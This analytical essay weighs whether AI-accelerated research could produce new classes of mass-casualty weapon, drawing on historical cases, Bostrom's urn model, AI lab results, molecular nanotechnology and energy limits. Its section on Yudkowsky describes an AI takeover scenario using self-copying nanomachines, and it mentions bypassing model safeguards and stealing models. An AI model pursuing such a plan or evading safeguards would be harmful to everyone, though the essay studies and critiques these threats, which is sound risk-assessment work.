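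Assessors could not have separated the real threats from the false ones by plausibility alone. Rutherford's scepticism was sound on the evidence of 1933, and so was scepticism about hafnium in 1999, but only Rutherford's was overturned by a later discovery. A better test, which assessors could have used at the time, was whether other scientists could reproduce a result or build on it. Physicists in several countries were building on Hahn's discovery within months, while no independent team had reproduced the hafnium result four years after the paper appeared. This test requires open publication, so it would not have helped the Allies learn of tabun, and sellers of red mercury used secrecy to explain away the lack of evidence.

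Publishing a claim lets assessors check it, but it can also help an enemy use it. Szilard saw this danger and tried to keep the chain reaction secret. According to Physics World, he was later glad that he hadn't begun searching for the reaction in Britain, because the work might have led Germany to the bomb first.

### How much four cases can prove

These cases are famous partly because they make good stories. Szilard is a standard example of someone who saw a dangerous technology coming and acted on it. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, announced a 72-page study by Katja Grace to check whether that story was true. Counting only the successful predictions also makes foresight look much easier than it was. Wells is remembered because a bomb like his was later built, but few people now cite the novelists who predicted death rays, which were just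 as popular in the fiction of the period.

The labels "foreseen" and "imagined" also depend on hindsight. In 1930, a sensible person might have put the atomic bomb and the death ray in the same category.

Gaps in the record are harder to correct for. Historians know about tabun largely because Germany lost the war and the victors seized its weapons and questioned its chemists. A state that found a new kind of weapon, kept it secret and never used it might leave no public trace, so the record probably includes too few missed threats. Abandoned programmes can disappear too. The hafnium bomb is well documented because physicists protested and the journalist Sharon Weinberger wrote a book about it, although an official warned former panel members in 2006 not to talk to her. Other failed projects presumably got no such attention, so the record probably includes too few imagined threats as well.

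Nobody knows which gap is larger, so the share of recorded threats that proved real is weak evidence of how likely the next strange claim is to be true. Any rate of new weapon classes calculated from this record would have the same problem. The cases are better evidence of what can happen. Tabun came out of civilian research with almost no warning, and the best specialists in the field produced fission for four years without recognising it.

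## The argument that AI could open new classes of weapon

Tabun came out of a search for insecticides, and Fermi's team split uranium while trying to make new elements. Neither group was looking for a weapon. If ordinary research turns up such things now and then, far more research might turn them up more often, and several writers expect AI to produce far more research. Their reasoning depends on five premises:

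1. Some harmful mechanisms are physically feasible, very destructive and still undiscovered.
2. Research finds such mechanisms, whether or not anyone is looking for them.
3. AI greatly multiplies the amount of research.
4. Somebody who is willing to use the resulting weapon can turn the design into hardware.
5. No adequate defence arrives first.

If all five premises are true, AI could lead to mass harm through a weapon that no developer tests for. Recent evidence mainly concerns the two premises about research, and it supports them much better in some fields than in others. Whether undiscovered mechanisms exist and whether defence would come too late are mostly matters of judgement. History supports the premise about hardware when applied to states, but much less when applied to individuals.

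### Who makes the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy, and that they can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

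Bostrom shows what a black ball might look like by changing one fact in Szilard's story. He imagines that a nuclear explosion had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the idea. A ban on nuclear physics would have led the excluded physicists to guess at the reason. Before long, any inventive science student could have worked out how to destroy a city. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew that when Szilard had his idea.

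Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it polices and governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop every small group from acting, countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He says whether the hypothesis is true is an open question, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

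A black ball need not be a new class of weapon. Home biology kits that let anyone with basic training kill millions would be a black ball, even though infection is an old mechanism. Nuclear weapons were a new class, but Bostrom counts them as grey. His hypothesis is about technology in general, so applying it to AI requires the further claim that AI will make people draw from the urn faster.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The dangers they list include new bioweapons, swarms of tiny drones, much larger nuclear arsenals, machines that build objects atom by atom, and technologies that nobody has yet "concretely anticipated". Most of the named examples are new agents, larger quantities or new means of delivery for known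 mechanisms. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, similarly puts bioweapons first, then warns that people may be unable to predict which dangerous technologies AI will help create.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, worry about the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" that would give the country that had it a decisive advantage. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a US Senate subcommittee the example of an AI so good at breaking through cyberdefences that a first strike would leave the enemy unable to respond with a cyberattack of its own. That would transform a war, but cyberattacks are already on every developer's list of threats. Mitre and Predd define a wonder weapon by the advantage it gives, so it need not belong to a new class of weapon.

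### Whether any mechanisms remain to be found

One objection to the argument is that the list of ways to kill large numbers of people may be nearly complete. Weapons burn, blast, irradiate, poison or infect people, or wreck something people depend on, and it is hard to think of another way. Governments have spent enormous sums on military research since 1945 and have mostly produced better versions of weapons they already had. Among the dangers AI developers usually test for, only cyberattacks are clearly newer than the atomic bomb.

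The usual reply is the example of nuclear weapons, which scientists first theorised only twelve years before Hiroshima, as 80,000 Hours points out. Somebody listing mechanisms in 1930 could have thought the list complete and would have missed the most destructive one. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, at least for physics. In 1930, nobody had discovered the neutron, and physicists could not explain why the sun shines. Physicists now understand ordinary matter far better, which leaves less room for a surprise of that size. There is more room in biology, since living things contain many systems that nobody has explained.

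The list also looks complete partly because its entries are broad enough to count even mirror bacteria as "infection". A person could therefore accept that no broad mechanism remains undiscovered and still expect AI to help create weapons that existing protections can't stop. This makes the argument easier to believe but its conclusion less novel. Developers already test for biological weapons, and some of those tests would probably detect part of the relevant ability.

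The argument rests on judgement about how much of nature people have explored, because nobody can point to an undiscovered mechanism as evidence and expert surveys don't measure the risk of new classes of weapon separately. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities at 12% by 2030, but that category includes help with ordinary chemical and biological weapons.

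### How much research AI could add

MacAskill and Moorhouse try to quantify the increase in research. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to contribute as much. On their figures from early 2025, the number of AI systems that companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because running costs were falling tenfold a year and the stock of computing hardware was growing 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI's growth hardly affects total research effort while its share is small, but once AI contributes as much as people do, the total starts to grow at nearly the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to reach that point within two decades, and perhaps much sooner.

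Research progress grows more slowly than research effort. The easiest discoveries tend to come first (economists call this "fishing out"), and people working in parallel often duplicate each other's work ("stepping on toes"). Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take a roughly 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade.

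A rough calculation gives a number of that size. At 4% a year, human effort would grow about fiftyfold over a century, and without that growth progress would slow as discoveries became harder. Doing the same work in a tenth of the time takes at least ten times as much effort at each stage. Multiplying fifty by ten gives 500, and duplicated work raises the figure further.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. Even when they raise the required growth to 10,000-fold to account for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the scenario exceeds it by a factor of a thousand, which is enough to allow for quite large errors. The scenario assumes that AI reaches human level across nearly all the thinking that research involves, which is a forecast.

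A bigger difficulty for the argument about weapons is that this calculation covers technology as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a century of progress could happen even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. That is a fair defence of their forecast, but if it came true in this way, there might be no new class of weapon. The premise that research finds harmful mechanisms has to hold in the particular fields where those mechanisms lie, and nobody knows which fields those are.

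The accidental discoveries of tabun and fission support the premise in a general way. No one knows whether ten times more research, or a million times more, would be enough to produce another such discovery.

### Proofs, enzymes and the laboratory bottleneck

AI's record in 2026 suggests that its progress in a field depends heavily on how researchers in that field check answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse had predicted that research would speed up most in fields that need only reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and least where experiments are slow or expensive. In mathematics, AI settled several long-standing open problems that year, often with proofs that a computer could check step by step.

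Mathematics suits AI because testing a wrong idea uses only computing time. A system can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures automatically, without waiting for a cell to grow or a part to arrive.

On 23 September, Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The company's scientists had asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that AI agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task, and a second reviewed it. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

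In a side investigation, an agent was reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, in a virus that infects bacteria, when it noticed a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

The side path is the most interesting part for the argument about new weapons. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional search software sorts data by features its programmers chose, so it misses any anomaly they didn't think of. Human experts can spot such anomalies, but they can't read billions of sequences. If AI agents can go through a whole database and notice things nobody told them to look for, they make possible a kind of search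 that was previously too laborious.

The search found a repeating pattern in some DNA. People then did all the laboratory work to investigate what the pattern does. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats give rise to a set of distinct short RNA molecules. When the company announced the system, it had not shown that the enzyme was active and did not know what the system was for.

Other biologists soon disputed that Claude had discovered anything. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the finding as his own team's work, which the team had been sharing with Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which collects the press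 coverage, the team had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on the team's conversations. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists can't see them.

Another complaint was that spotting an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes this view to a biologist whose post the head of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the *New York Times* that many researchers already knew about these systems.

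These complaints affect the weapons argument in different ways. If Claude got the pattern from Mestre's team, we would learn little from the case about what AI can notice unaided, but nobody has produced evidence that this happened. If a few specialists already knew about the pattern, Claude only matched them, but it did so in less than a day, which still multiplies research effort. The complaint about function is the most damaging, because a weapon depends on what a thing does, and an attacker cannot use a DNA pattern whose function is unknown.

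Protein design shows the same gap between thinking and testing. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes using two models to design small proteins that attach to 15 chosen targets. Such work used to take engineers months for each target, and testing the designs in a laboratory still takes weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that two outside firms made and tested the proteins, and that some of the best attached several times more tightly than anything in the published literature. Anthropic says a success rate of 10 to 15% is typical in the field. Designers usually can't tell which designs will work until somebody makes them.

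So the need for experiments may hold AI back even if it has plenty of ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this problem but offer several replies. AI could reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Where experiments are unavoidable, AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking to choose the most informative ones. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories and, later, to staff them with robots.

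Those replies seem weaker for a mechanism that nobody has observed. Simulations and old data are most reliable close to what scientists have already measured, and a new mechanism is likely to lie some distance from that. There may be exceptions, such as an effect that follows from well-known equations but hasn't been calculated. Still, the need for laboratory work probably slows the discovery of new weapon classes more than it slows discovery in the average field, though nobody has measured by how much.

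### From a design to a weapon in willing hands

Mitre told the senators that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building it, but that technical progress in related fields is lowering the barriers. According to Axios, making a genuinely new pathogen currently takes rare expertise, specialised equipment and years of failed experiments. A weapon of a new class could be even harder to build, since no supplier would sell its parts and nobody would have practised making it. It could also be easier, because not every destructive technology has to depend on something as hard to make as nuclear material, as Bostrom's story about glass and a battery illustrates.

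States have the most to gain from a design that is hard to build. They own laboratories and factories and can absorb years of failure, as Germany did with its tabun plant. 80,000 Hours thinks they are also more likely than terrorists to have the right AI, because large companies and powerful governments will probably control it. Others might get round that control by stealing a model, bypassing its safeguards, or adapting one that a developer has released for anyone to download. Axios notes that downloadable models are improving quickly, but that the most advanced models are much more likely to have the computing power to create something new.

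If only states can build the weapon, the argument depends on a state being willing to use it. The few people who want to destroy civilisation would lack the means, and most governments have no such wish. Bostrom allows for this with a subtler kind of black ball, a technology that makes war more destructive and favours whoever strikes first. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a truly effective missile defence. A nuclear power that had one could attack without fearing retaliation, and a rival who saw it coming might attack before it was ready. Even a weapon that doesn't exist can cause instability. 80,000 Hours cites research from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute which found that a state's mere belief in an opponent's new nuclear capability can upset deterrence. The Pentagon's interest in hafnium, partly encouraged by reports of Russian interest, was a harmless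 example of a similar problem.

Mitre's testimony also gives a reason to doubt that a wonder weapon would be decisive. The history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology widely matters more than inventing it first. A country with one working prototype may have to reorganise its forces, train people and build the weapon in quantity before it has any real advantage, and by then its rivals may know what to copy.

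A weapon that is hard to make can still endanger everyone. Bostrom points out that the more destructive a single use would be, the fewer people need to be capable of it for the weapon to be a serious threat. One government with a weapon that destroys a continent could be as worrying as thousands of people with a weapon that destroys a street. The twentieth century shows that governments will pay for new weapons of mass destruction and sometimes use them. There is much less evidence that an individual or a small group could turn an unprecedented design into a working device, and their record of sticking to familiar methods is evidence against it.

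### Whether defence arrives in time

In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers a dangerous technology and closes when protection becomes good enough and cheap enough. For some technologies no protection may be possible, in which case the vulnerability is permanent.

AI helps defenders too. It could screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for signs of a secret weapons programme or speed up work on treatments. Defenders may also have more AI than attackers if most advanced AI stays with large companies and governments. MacAskill and Moorhouse support deliberately developing protective technology first, such as protective equipment, ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air, and systems to track new pathogens. Even so, they think rapid technological progress would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, partly because drone swarms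 are currently much cheaper to build than to stop.

All these defences respond to dangers that somebody has described. When a threat is unspecified, whoever discovers it has a head start, because defenders can't design a specific protection until they learn what it must protect against. The inventor can also skip steps such as safety testing, while a defender's new medicine has to go through human trials, which MacAskill and Moorhouse list among the things that AI can't easily speed up. Slow physical work may delay the weapon, but it is a serious problem if it also delays the cure.

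Faster research would also shorten the warning time. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the twentieth century had run at ten times its actual speed, about 200 days would have separated the discovery of fission from the first atomic test. Roosevelt's badly managed committee achieved very little in far longer than that. Governments might use AI to decide faster, but elections, court cases and treaty negotiations keep to human schedules.

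Nuclear weapons are also the best evidence against this premise. Frisch and Peierls were right that there was no effective defence, and there is still no reliable protection against a large nuclear attack. Civilisation has nevertheless survived, through some mixture of deterrence, treaties, luck and the difficulty of getting fissile material. Only nine states have the weapons, and Bostrom says that no other group is believed ever to have had one. A world without a technical defence can therefore survive if the weapon is hard to make and other countries know it exists. They need to know because inspectors and treaties offer little help against a secret weapon.

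Defenders could gain time by looking for the weapon before an enemy does. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre urged the US government to experiment with AI, to ask what the "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" are, and to plan for the possibility that China develops one first. Such a search might give defenders years of warning. But it would also be a weapons programme, or something close to one, and a rival who heard about it would have good reason to start its own.

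## Nanotechnology, new materials and unexplored physics

People who try to name the weapon that AI might help invent usually mention tiny machines that build things atom by atom, new materials, or undiscovered physics. Researchers have worked out some of these ideas in far more detail than others. Scientists have argued about the tiny machines for forty years, and one has calculated how quickly they could consume all life on Earth. Nobody seems to have explained in similar detail how a new material would kill people.

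### Building atom by atom

The American engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed molecular assemblers, machines small enough to hold individual reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. Drexler thought an assembler could build almost anything with perfect precision, including another assembler, so one machine could quickly become an enormous number. He also warned that machines copying themselves in the wild might consume plants and animals for material and energy, a scenario known as "grey goo".

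Drexler later concentrated on factories that would stay in one place. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that took up his ideas, describes a machine that might fit on a desk and would need simple gases, electricity and cooling. A machine like that can't spread across the countryside, but its owner could use it to make weapons cheaply and in secret. Many of those weapons would belong to classes that already exist.

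The best-known argument about whether molecular assemblers are possible is an exchange of four letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on carbon molecules, had argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction. He argued that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit, and that the atoms they handled would stick to them.

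Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, as enzymes do, and the atoms in each molecule would stay attached to their neighbours. Smalley objected that enzymes work in water and can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. To get an enzyme's precision without water, he wrote, Drexler would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices would do the job that water and random motion do in a cell, and that designers could avoid any reaction that gave the wrong product. Smalley suspected that this would leave very few reactions.

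By the end, Smalley and Drexler were disagreeing about how many reactions a machine can control by position alone. Experiments could answer that, but their letters contain no experimental results. Both men also had reasons to argue beyond chemistry. Smalley complained that Drexler had frightened children, and Drexler warned that failing to develop the technology would be like disarming unilaterally.

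That same month, Congress passed a law requesting an official opinion. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found that Drexler's analysis used accepted science, but that many of its key concepts had not been demonstrated. It concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency such machines might reach "cannot be reliably predicted". It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which turned out to be right, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. The council recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, welcomed this advice in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

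### What the experiments have shown

Progress was slow for most of the next two decades, as the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal recounts in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). The Nanofactory Collaboration had hoped to sell nanofactories by 2030, but nearly everyone in it worked on theory. In one simulation, a proposed tool failed four times out of five to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface, but in a later one it succeeded every time. The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images, then switched to silicon, which is easier to work with.

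titotal concluded that the field was "fairly dead", and guessed that at the current rate of research a working nanofactory was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all.

The field has since revived, at least in one laboratory, CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, which belongs to a company that prints banknotes. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by one of its scientists, announced the company's first experimental paper in August 2025. Nine months later, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported placing carbon atoms, two at a time, at chosen points on a silicon surface. Placing a single pair worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%), and the hardest of the four steps they measured worked in 27 of 32 (84%). They also bonded new pairs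 to pairs already in place, making a structure nobody had reported before. Their largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. They did all of this at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the theorists who led the Nanofactory Collaboration, are co-authors, and Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* traces the experiments to more than twenty years of their theoretical work. A biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* credits the company with resolving the question of feasibility. That is a fair answer to Smalley's bluntest claim, that pushing two molecules together will mostly give the wrong reaction, but his better objection, that few reactions would work, still stands. So far the company has only removed hydrogen, carbon and silicon atoms and added pairs of carbon atoms.

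The results are also a long way from a machine that copies itself. The National Research Council pointed out that errors accumulate with the number of parts. Freitas once estimated that the simplest self-copying machine would need about 70 million atoms. Placing two at a time would take 35 million steps. If nobody could repair mistakes, a 50% chance of finishing without one would require an error rate of about one in 50 million steps. The most reliable step in the 2026 paper failed about once in 36 attempts. Operators can inspect the surface and try to correct errors, so the real requirement may be less severe, but each check takes time and they would need to make millions of them.

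AI might speed this up. In 2023, titotal expected it to help with some calculations and parts of the experiments, but thought that preparing samples and finding out what had gone wrong would stay slow. At the time, titotal mostly used AI for coding and paperwork, and the analysis covered only the next decade or so and assumed no intelligence explosion. The 60-year guess is therefore a poor guide to what the AI systems of 2026 could add.

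An assessor should become much more concerned if somebody builds a molecular machine that can build useful parts, or if error rates fall by several orders of magnitude. Larger patterns made at the present error rate would be much less concerning.

### How fast self-copying machines could spread

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, assumed that grey goo was possible and asked how long it would take to consume the living world. If each machine could copy itself in 100 seconds and nothing slowed the process, a single machine weighing about 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms could grow into 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines in roughly two hours, using all the carbon in living things.

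Self-replicating machines could not turn all living things into copies of themselves within hours, because the waste heat would burn the plants and animals they were feeding on. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat. Living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms in total, so converting them all would release around 5 × 10²³ joules.

A slower process gives the planet time to radiate the heat into space. Freitas calculated the resulting temperature with the standard formula for a warm body:

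P = 4πR²εσT⁴

Here P is the total power reaching the surface from the sun and the machines, R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. If the process takes about 20 months, the machines add roughly 10¹⁶ watts, or 6% of the sunlight the planet receives. Because P is proportional to T⁴, a 6% increase in P raises T by only about 1.4%, or 4°C. Freitas thought climate monitoring would detect this change immediately. Faster machines would run hotter and be easier to detect. Slower ones might escape detection by heat alone, but they would need many years, and plants would grow back in the meantime.

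The 20-month estimate depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler suggested that a nearly perfect process might waste only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. At that efficiency, and with the same 4°C of warming, the last and slowest stage would take about 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that came close to this efficiency, and pointed out that after billions of years of evolution, living things still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they take from the air. That makes the longer estimate more plausible, but it still rests on an assumption about engineering, and the laws of physics alone don't guarantee that much warning.

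Detecting the machines is also easier than stopping them. Freitas proposed defensive nanomachines, including a fleet that would check living cells all over the world. Hal Finney, a computer scientist, objected that such a fleet would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while its targets could be quite crude. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, agreed with him. This seems to be the strongest criticism of Freitas's paper, because 20 months' warning helps only people who have a defence or can build one in that time.

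Freitas's policy proposals depend less on future technology. He wanted continuous satellite monitoring of the Earth's surface for unexplained heat, a long-term programme of research into defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological machines that could copy themselves and find their own food. But *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) argues that a general ban on nanotechnology would fail, and would mostly slow down the responsible groups working on protection.

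### The nanobot as an argument about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and thinks that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, often uses nanotechnology as an example. His essay *AGI Ruin* describes an AI system that uses ordinary laboratories to obtain crude molecular machines. These build better ones, until self-copying "diamondoid bacteria" spread around the world and kill everybody at once. He argues that a superhuman AI could do at least this much, and would probably think of something better. titotal found no use of the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" before Yudkowsky's.

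titotal thinks that an AI system that tried this would face many of the same obstacles as human chemists. Exact calculations of how molecules behave are too difficult, approximate ones can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and somebody has to order parts and maintain the equipment. A large automated laboratory might remove some of these delays, but somebody would have to build it first, without help from nanotechnology. titotal also thinks that people would have a very good chance of detecting the attempt if they looked for it.

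When the post appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, readers argued about what it would prove if it were entirely correct. One compared Yudkowsky to someone who warns that a very resourceful saboteur is going to sink a ship and, when asked how, suggests that the saboteur could blow up the boilers. An engineer who shows that the boilers are safe has ruled out one method, but the saboteur may know others. Another reader replied that if people listed the ten clearest ways to sink the ship and none of them worked, everyone should feel a bit safer, so the failure of one should make them feel slightly safer too.

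The second reader has the better argument, although the adjustment may be small. Examples are some evidence because people choose the most convincing ones they can find. If someone's confidence in an unknown weapon stays the same whenever a known candidate fails, that confidence must rest on something else, such as a belief about how far AI will surpass human scientists. That belief might be correct, but studying molecular machines is a poor way to test it.

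Some readers said that modified bacteria could do the same job without any diamond. They may be right, but that is a different threat, and biologists can say much more about it.

### New materials

AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate single molecules to build materials. Most of the excitement about AI and materials, however, has been about prediction.

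In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that a program called GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 were stable. "Stable" means that, according to the calculation, the crystal is unlikely to break up into other compounds. A prediction of stability doesn't include a way to make the crystal or a use for it. Laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, so the predictions clearly had some value.

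The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the results in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, believable and useful. Many were minor variations on known crystals, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. A related project, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called the A-Lab, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists reviewed its data and concluded that it had made no new materials, partly because the software had analyzed the measurements incorrectly.

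Later systems have tried to design crystals with a chosen property. In 2025, Microsoft's team made one compound that its MatterGen program had proposed, and its stiffness was within about 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that the compound had been in the scientific literature since the 1970s and was in MatterGen's training data. The result was still progress toward designing useful materials, though not toward discovering new ones.

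Even a new and useful material may be hard to produce in quantity. Atomscale's *Charting the Path from Atom to Scale* argues that most of the materials the next technologies need are already known and that the difficulty is manufacturing them. The company works on manufacturing, so it has an interest in saying so, but its example is a good one. Intel needed more than ten years to make a new insulator practical for computer chips. (The insulator contains hafnium, but has nothing to do with the supposed hafnium bomb.)

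The bigger problem with materials as a route to new weapons is that they seldom harm people by themselves. Those that do, by poisoning people or exploding, already count as chemical weapons or explosives. Other new materials are usually components, which may make a missile lighter or a submarine quieter. Such improvements can matter enormously in a war, and a state might well want AI to help find them, but the resulting weapons still belong to known classes. To treat materials as a source of new classes, an assessor would need at least a rough description of how one could cause mass harm in some other way.

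### Energy as a limit on weapons

Nobody can describe undiscovered physics, so people who worry about it mostly point to the precedent of fission. But because energy is conserved, a weapon that works by blast or heat can't release more energy than it carries or draws from its surroundings. This limit applies even if the weapon uses a process that nobody has discovered.

The table compares how much energy different sources hold. The figures for wood and fat don't count the weight of the oxygen they take from the air.

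| Source | Megajoules per kilogram | Compared with TNT |
|---|---|---|
| TNT | 4.2 | 1 |
| Wood, burned in air | 19 | 4.5 times |
| Fat, burned in air | 39 | 9 times |
| Uranium, complete fission | 80 million | 19 million times |
| Heavy hydrogen, complete fusion | 340 million | 80 million times |
| Any matter, if all its mass became energy | 90 billion | 21 billion times |

Explosives such as TNT hold less energy per kilogram than wood. They are dangerous because they release it in an instant and need no air.

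The huge gap in the middle of the table comes from the structure of atoms. Chemical reactions rearrange the outer electrons and typically release a few electronvolts per atom. One electronvolt per carbon atom equals 8 megajoules per kilogram. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts. Ordinary chemistry cannot close that gap, because even the strongest chemical bonds hold only about ten electronvolts.

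New materials can't get round this limit either. A compressed spring, spinning wheel or powerful magnet stores energy, but breaks when the strain becomes too great for the bonds that hold it together. It can therefore store at most about as much energy per kilogram as a chemical fuel, and usually far less.

With these facts, an assessor who knows where a weapon's energy comes from can estimate the most it could release, without knowing anything else about how it works. A one-tonne weapon that relies only on the energy it carries, and draws none of it from atomic nuclei, couldn't release more than the equivalent of about 24 tonnes of TNT, even at a very generous 100 megajoules per kilogram. The Hiroshima bomb released the equivalent of about 15,000 tonnes.

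The limit is much less reassuring for unknown processes inside the nucleus. The only absolute ceiling is the last row of the table, which is about a thousand times higher than fission, so any further reassurance has to come from other arguments. Most atomic nuclei are already close to their lowest energy, so they have little to release. Nuclear isomers, such as the one in the hafnium controversy, are exceptions, but they are scarce. Antimatter would release all its mass as energy when it met ordinary matter, but nobody can mine it, and making it takes vastly more energy than it releases. The accelerators of Rutherford's day also used more energy than they released, yet researchers still discovered fission five years after his moonshine speech, so nobody can entirely exclude another such surprise.

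This assessment would change only if someone found a large store of energy that physicists have overlooked, or an easy way to release a known one, and independent laboratories reproduced the result. A claimed weapon with no identified energy source deserves very little attention.

Conservation of energy does little to limit weapons that don't work by force. A lethal dose of a nerve agent holds very little energy, and so does a computer program that shuts down a hospital. Some weapons also release energy already present in their surroundings, as when somebody sets fire to a dry forest with a match. During the Second World War, physicists at the American bomb project had to check whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

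The first machine in a self-copying system can be too small to see, because its descendants get their energy from whatever they consume. Freitas estimated that the living matter on an average square metre of land holds about ten times as much energy as the sun delivers there in a clear eight-hour day. Rocks contain almost no energy that such machines could use. Burning every living thing on Earth would release about 10²³ joules, equal to some 24 million megatons of TNT and thousands of times the combined yield of the world's nuclear weapons.

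So the eventual harm is limited by the energy in the surroundings, not by the energy in the original device. By Freitas's figures, living matter holds only about a fifth of the energy that the machines would need to convert all of it, so they would run short unless they also used sunlight. Even so, most life could die long before the conversion was complete. The conversion would also produce waste heat that would reveal the machines.

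### Which of these threats anyone can assess

Grey goo comes closest to having a full threat model. The harm is clear, Freitas has calculated how it might unfold, and the Nanofactory Collaboration has set out stages of development that outsiders can compare with published experiments. The model is weakest on the intermediate steps, because nobody knows how to get from 18 carbon atoms on a cold surface to a machine that survives outdoors. The threat is still foreseen only in outline, but assessors can at least tell whether it is getting closer.

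For new materials, an assessor can measure how well AI predicts crystals and how often chemists manage to make them, but cannot tell which results would be dangerous without knowing how they could cause harm. Counting new materials would therefore be a poor measure of the risk. It makes more sense to watch for improvements to particular weapons, as military analysts already do.

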